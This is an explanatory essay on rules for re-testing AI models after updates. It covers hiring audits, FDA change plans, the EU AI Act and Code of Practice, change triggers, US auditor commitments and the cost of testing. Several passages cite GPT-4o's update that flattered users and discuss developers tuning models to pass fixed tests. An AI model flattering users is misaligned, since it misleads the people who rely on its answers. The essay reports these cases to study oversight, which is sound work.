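A company can prove which version of a model it is serving without having tested that version for safety. Whether it must run a new test depends on the rules for its product. Some rules require a new test at fixed intervals, such as every year. Others require one after certain events, such as a significant change to the model. A regulator can also approve a range of changes in advance, so the company needs new approval only for changes outside that range.

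### A fixed interval

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it "no more than one year prior to" its use. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

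A yearly deadline is easy to enforce because an official only has to check the audit's date. It also requires a new audit even when nobody knows the model has changed. But the evidence can be out of date for most of the year. If the provider released an update a month after the audit and the ratio for women fell to 0.60, the employer could keep citing 0.75 for another 11 months. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so an audit at launch would have covered only the first of six versions.

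Since another company usually controls the model, Facchini would require providers to announce changes and identify the model version in every API response. Employers could then order a new audit when the model changes.

### Changes approved in advance

Medical devices that use AI raise a similar problem, because a manufacturer may want to retrain a device every month while a regulator's review takes much longer. In the United States, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with the device. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer doesn't need to submit a new application for a change that is "consistent with" the approved plan.

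The FDA's guidance for AI devices divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol that explains how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and what results the model must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The plan also has to state whether an update will go to every device or adapt each one to its hospital. If a learning system adapts to each hospital, its separate copies may need separate tests.

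For example, a plan for software that detects skin cancer might allow monthly retraining on new images from the same types of camera. Each version would have to find at least 90% of the cancers in a test set and do about equally well on light and dark skin. The manufacturer could release any version that passed, but would need the FDA's permission before using the software to diagnose a different disease.

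The tests in such a plan have to allow for repeated attempts. If every monthly version were slightly below the required standard and had a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass within a year would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The manufacturer may also gradually tune the software to the test images if they are the same every month.

The EU's AI Act has a comparable provision for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring. Before selling such a system, the provider must do a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appear in the technical documentation.

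The exemption lets providers update a system frequently without repeating the whole assessment. It offers less outside scrutiny than the FDA's procedure, because providers usually assess hiring tools and most other listed uses themselves. It also suits a company that trains its own model better than one that builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's API, because the second company cannot describe OpenAI's changes in advance.

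These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Advance approval works best for a product with one purpose and a measurable standard of success. A general-purpose chatbot has no single score comparable to the cancer detection rate. Its developer could still set limits on particular behaviours, such as a minimum refusal rate, and use simulated histories to show that the system is likely to stay within them.

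### Events under the EU Code

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models. Companies can meet the AI Act's safety requirements for the most advanced of these models by following the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

A company that signs the Code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model before releasing it. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation, it must update the report. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation for each answer, a serious incident and the discovery that earlier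 tests were inaccurate.

When the company causes the problem by deliberately changing the model, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before offering the changed version. It may reuse parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. For its most capable models, the company must also provide an updated report at least every six months, even if no event has required one. It can skip this if the model has not changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

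Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests, which can be automatic. It chooses when to run them, for instance every week or after a certain amount of further training, and explains its choice to the AI Office. These tests are useful for a model that changes gradually, because each update may be too small on its own to require a new report. At Composer's fastest rate, a company would release nearly 900 versions in six months.

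A full assessment must include independent outside evaluators unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or the company searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. The Code does not allow these evaluators to depend financially on the company. They should have at least 20 business days for most tests and suitable access to the model, which can include its activations and a version with few safeguards.

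The Code also requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including any written reasoning and the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not train on these evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They also may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are much stronger than those researchers get under ordinary API terms, but each company publishes its own criteria for choosing the evaluators.

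The exemption for similarly safe models could let the kind of update that went wrong at OpenAI skip a full assessment. A company can use an earlier version as the reference if that version passed a full assessment or came out before the Code, and there are no other reasons to think its risks are unacceptable. The new version must score no higher on short tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no difference in behaviour that is likely to materially raise the risk, and foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm.

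GPT-4o's flattery could have passed these checks, because OpenAI had no launch test for it and expected the update to be subtle. Flattery also may not count as one of the large-scale risks the Code covers, though harmful manipulation does. Whether a company must test an update therefore still depends heavily on what it already measures.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission will be able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, among other powers. With access, officials could check a company's judgement that an update was minor, but they would first need a reason to look. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks, so outsiders may not learn that an update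 led to a new assessment.

### Why computing power is a poor measure of change

The Commission's 2025 guidelines also set an indicative threshold for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. Such a company takes on a provider's duties for its changes if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

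This threshold is easy to calculate, but it measures how much training a change takes rather than its effect. Removing a filter or rewriting the system prompt requires no training. A small amount of training can also have a large effect, as with the models that became unsafe after one step. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the threshold applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the surrounding system.

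It would not have helped with GPT-4o either, since the guidelines treat a model that its original developer trains further as the same model. The Code is better suited to such changes, because its reports must include the system prompt and describe safeguards such as filters. Removing a filter could undermine a report's explanation of why the model's risks were acceptable. But a company could decide that a new system prompt made no material difference and leave the report unchanged.

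### Three triggers applied to one update

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the vague idea of a material change with three triggers. A capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation when a benchmark score moves past a set limit, when refusals on a fixed set of requests change significantly, or when the model gains a new dangerous ability. A drift trigger requires updated documentation when the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift too far. A component trigger requires the company to log and disclose, within a fixed period, changes to parts such as the system prompt, filters, tools or routing.

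The table applies these triggers to an invented update of an office assistant, with invented limits. Abraham and Bucknall describe the numbers in their proposal as illustrations too.

| Measurement | Last fully tested version | Updated version | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks solved | 70% | 72% | 5 points | No trigger |
| Harmful requests refused | 96% | 91% | 3 points | Capability trigger |
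| Answers in the requested format | 99% | 93% | 4 points | Drift trigger |
| System prompt | Original | Rewritten | Any change | Component trigger |

The company would have to re-evaluate the assistant, update its documentation and disclose the new system prompt, even if the weights were the same and the new prompt had caused every change in the table. This is the proposal's main advantage over a limit on computation.

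The number of test requests also matters. With 1,000 harmful requests for each version, the difference between 96% and 91% is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100, it is about 1.4 times the standard error, and an unchanged assistant could easily produce a gap that large. A regulator would have to specify the size of the test as well as the limit, or companies would face many false alarms.

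Which earlier version a company uses for comparison matters just as much. If ten updates each lowered the refusal rate by one point, none would exceed a three-point limit when compared only with the version before it. Compared with the last fully evaluated version, the fourth update would exceed the limit. Using that version for comparison would also stop a company from splitting a large change into small ones to avoid a test. Barez's proposed limit on drift also measures change from the tested version.

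A capability trigger would have required a re-evaluation of GPT-4o in April 2025 if the fixed set of tests had covered flattery. Otherwise, the change in tone might have activated only the drift trigger, which leads to better documentation but no new safety test. OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt would have activated the component trigger, but that trigger requires only disclosure, so OpenAI could still have made the repair on Sunday night.

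Companies may also train their models to do well on the trigger tests. A developer who knew the fixed set of harmful requests could keep the refusal rate at 96% on those requests while it fell on others. This can happen without deliberate cheating, because engineers often use the same tests to choose between versions. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but acknowledge that neither would remove the problem.

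When an updated model is tested on new questions, a lower score may mean that the questions are harder, not that the model is worse. The evaluator can solve this by giving the new questions to both versions, but only if the company keeps the old version available. Outsiders can run capability and drift tests through an API, but to detect component changes, they would have to rely on the company's disclosures or an inspection.

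### Outside auditors for six US companies

In the United States, the main federal commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord gave no deadlines, but the companies later agreed to dates, which the White House published on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

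| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

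The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the auditor's job as monitoring model safety. That wording suggests continuing work, which would suit models that change after release. But the published milestones do not specify what access the auditors will get, whether an update will require a new test, or whether the public will see the findings. Stan notes that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract before any testing begins.

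The companies will also choose their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want researchers to explore payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. The published milestones include none of these safeguards.

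Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the US government has a separate framework for vetting advanced models before release, but the White House does not plan to publish it. Only a select group of companies will know the details, so outsiders cannot tell which updates count as new models under the framework.

### The cost of testing again

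Frequent testing is expensive. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer evaluations take up staff time and can delay releases. A delay keeps customers on the old version, which may be less safe than the new one. But Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

A simple calculation shows how these costs compare. Suppose a full test costs C, harmful changes occur at an average rate of λ per day, and each does h of damage per day until a test finds it. If the company tests every T days, a harmful change lasts T/2 days on average before discovery. The average daily cost is then

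C/T + λhT/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2C/λh). With a test that costs $200,000, one harmful change a year and damage of $20,000 a day, the best interval is about 85 days. The tests and the damage would each cost about $850,000 a year.

Testing every update before release would cost $1 million a year for a model with five updates a year. That is less than the $1.7 million total for testing at intervals, provided the tests catch every harmful change and nothing changes between updates. For a model updated every five hours, the same policy would cost about $350 million a year, so cheap automatic checks make more sense. If a check cost $500 and could find the same problem, the best interval would be about four days. However, a cheap check will miss some problems, and no interval is acceptable for irreversible harm.

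The company pays for the tests, but its users and the public may suffer most of the damage. If the company in this example bore only a tenth of the damage, its cheapest interval between tests would rise from 85 days to about 270.
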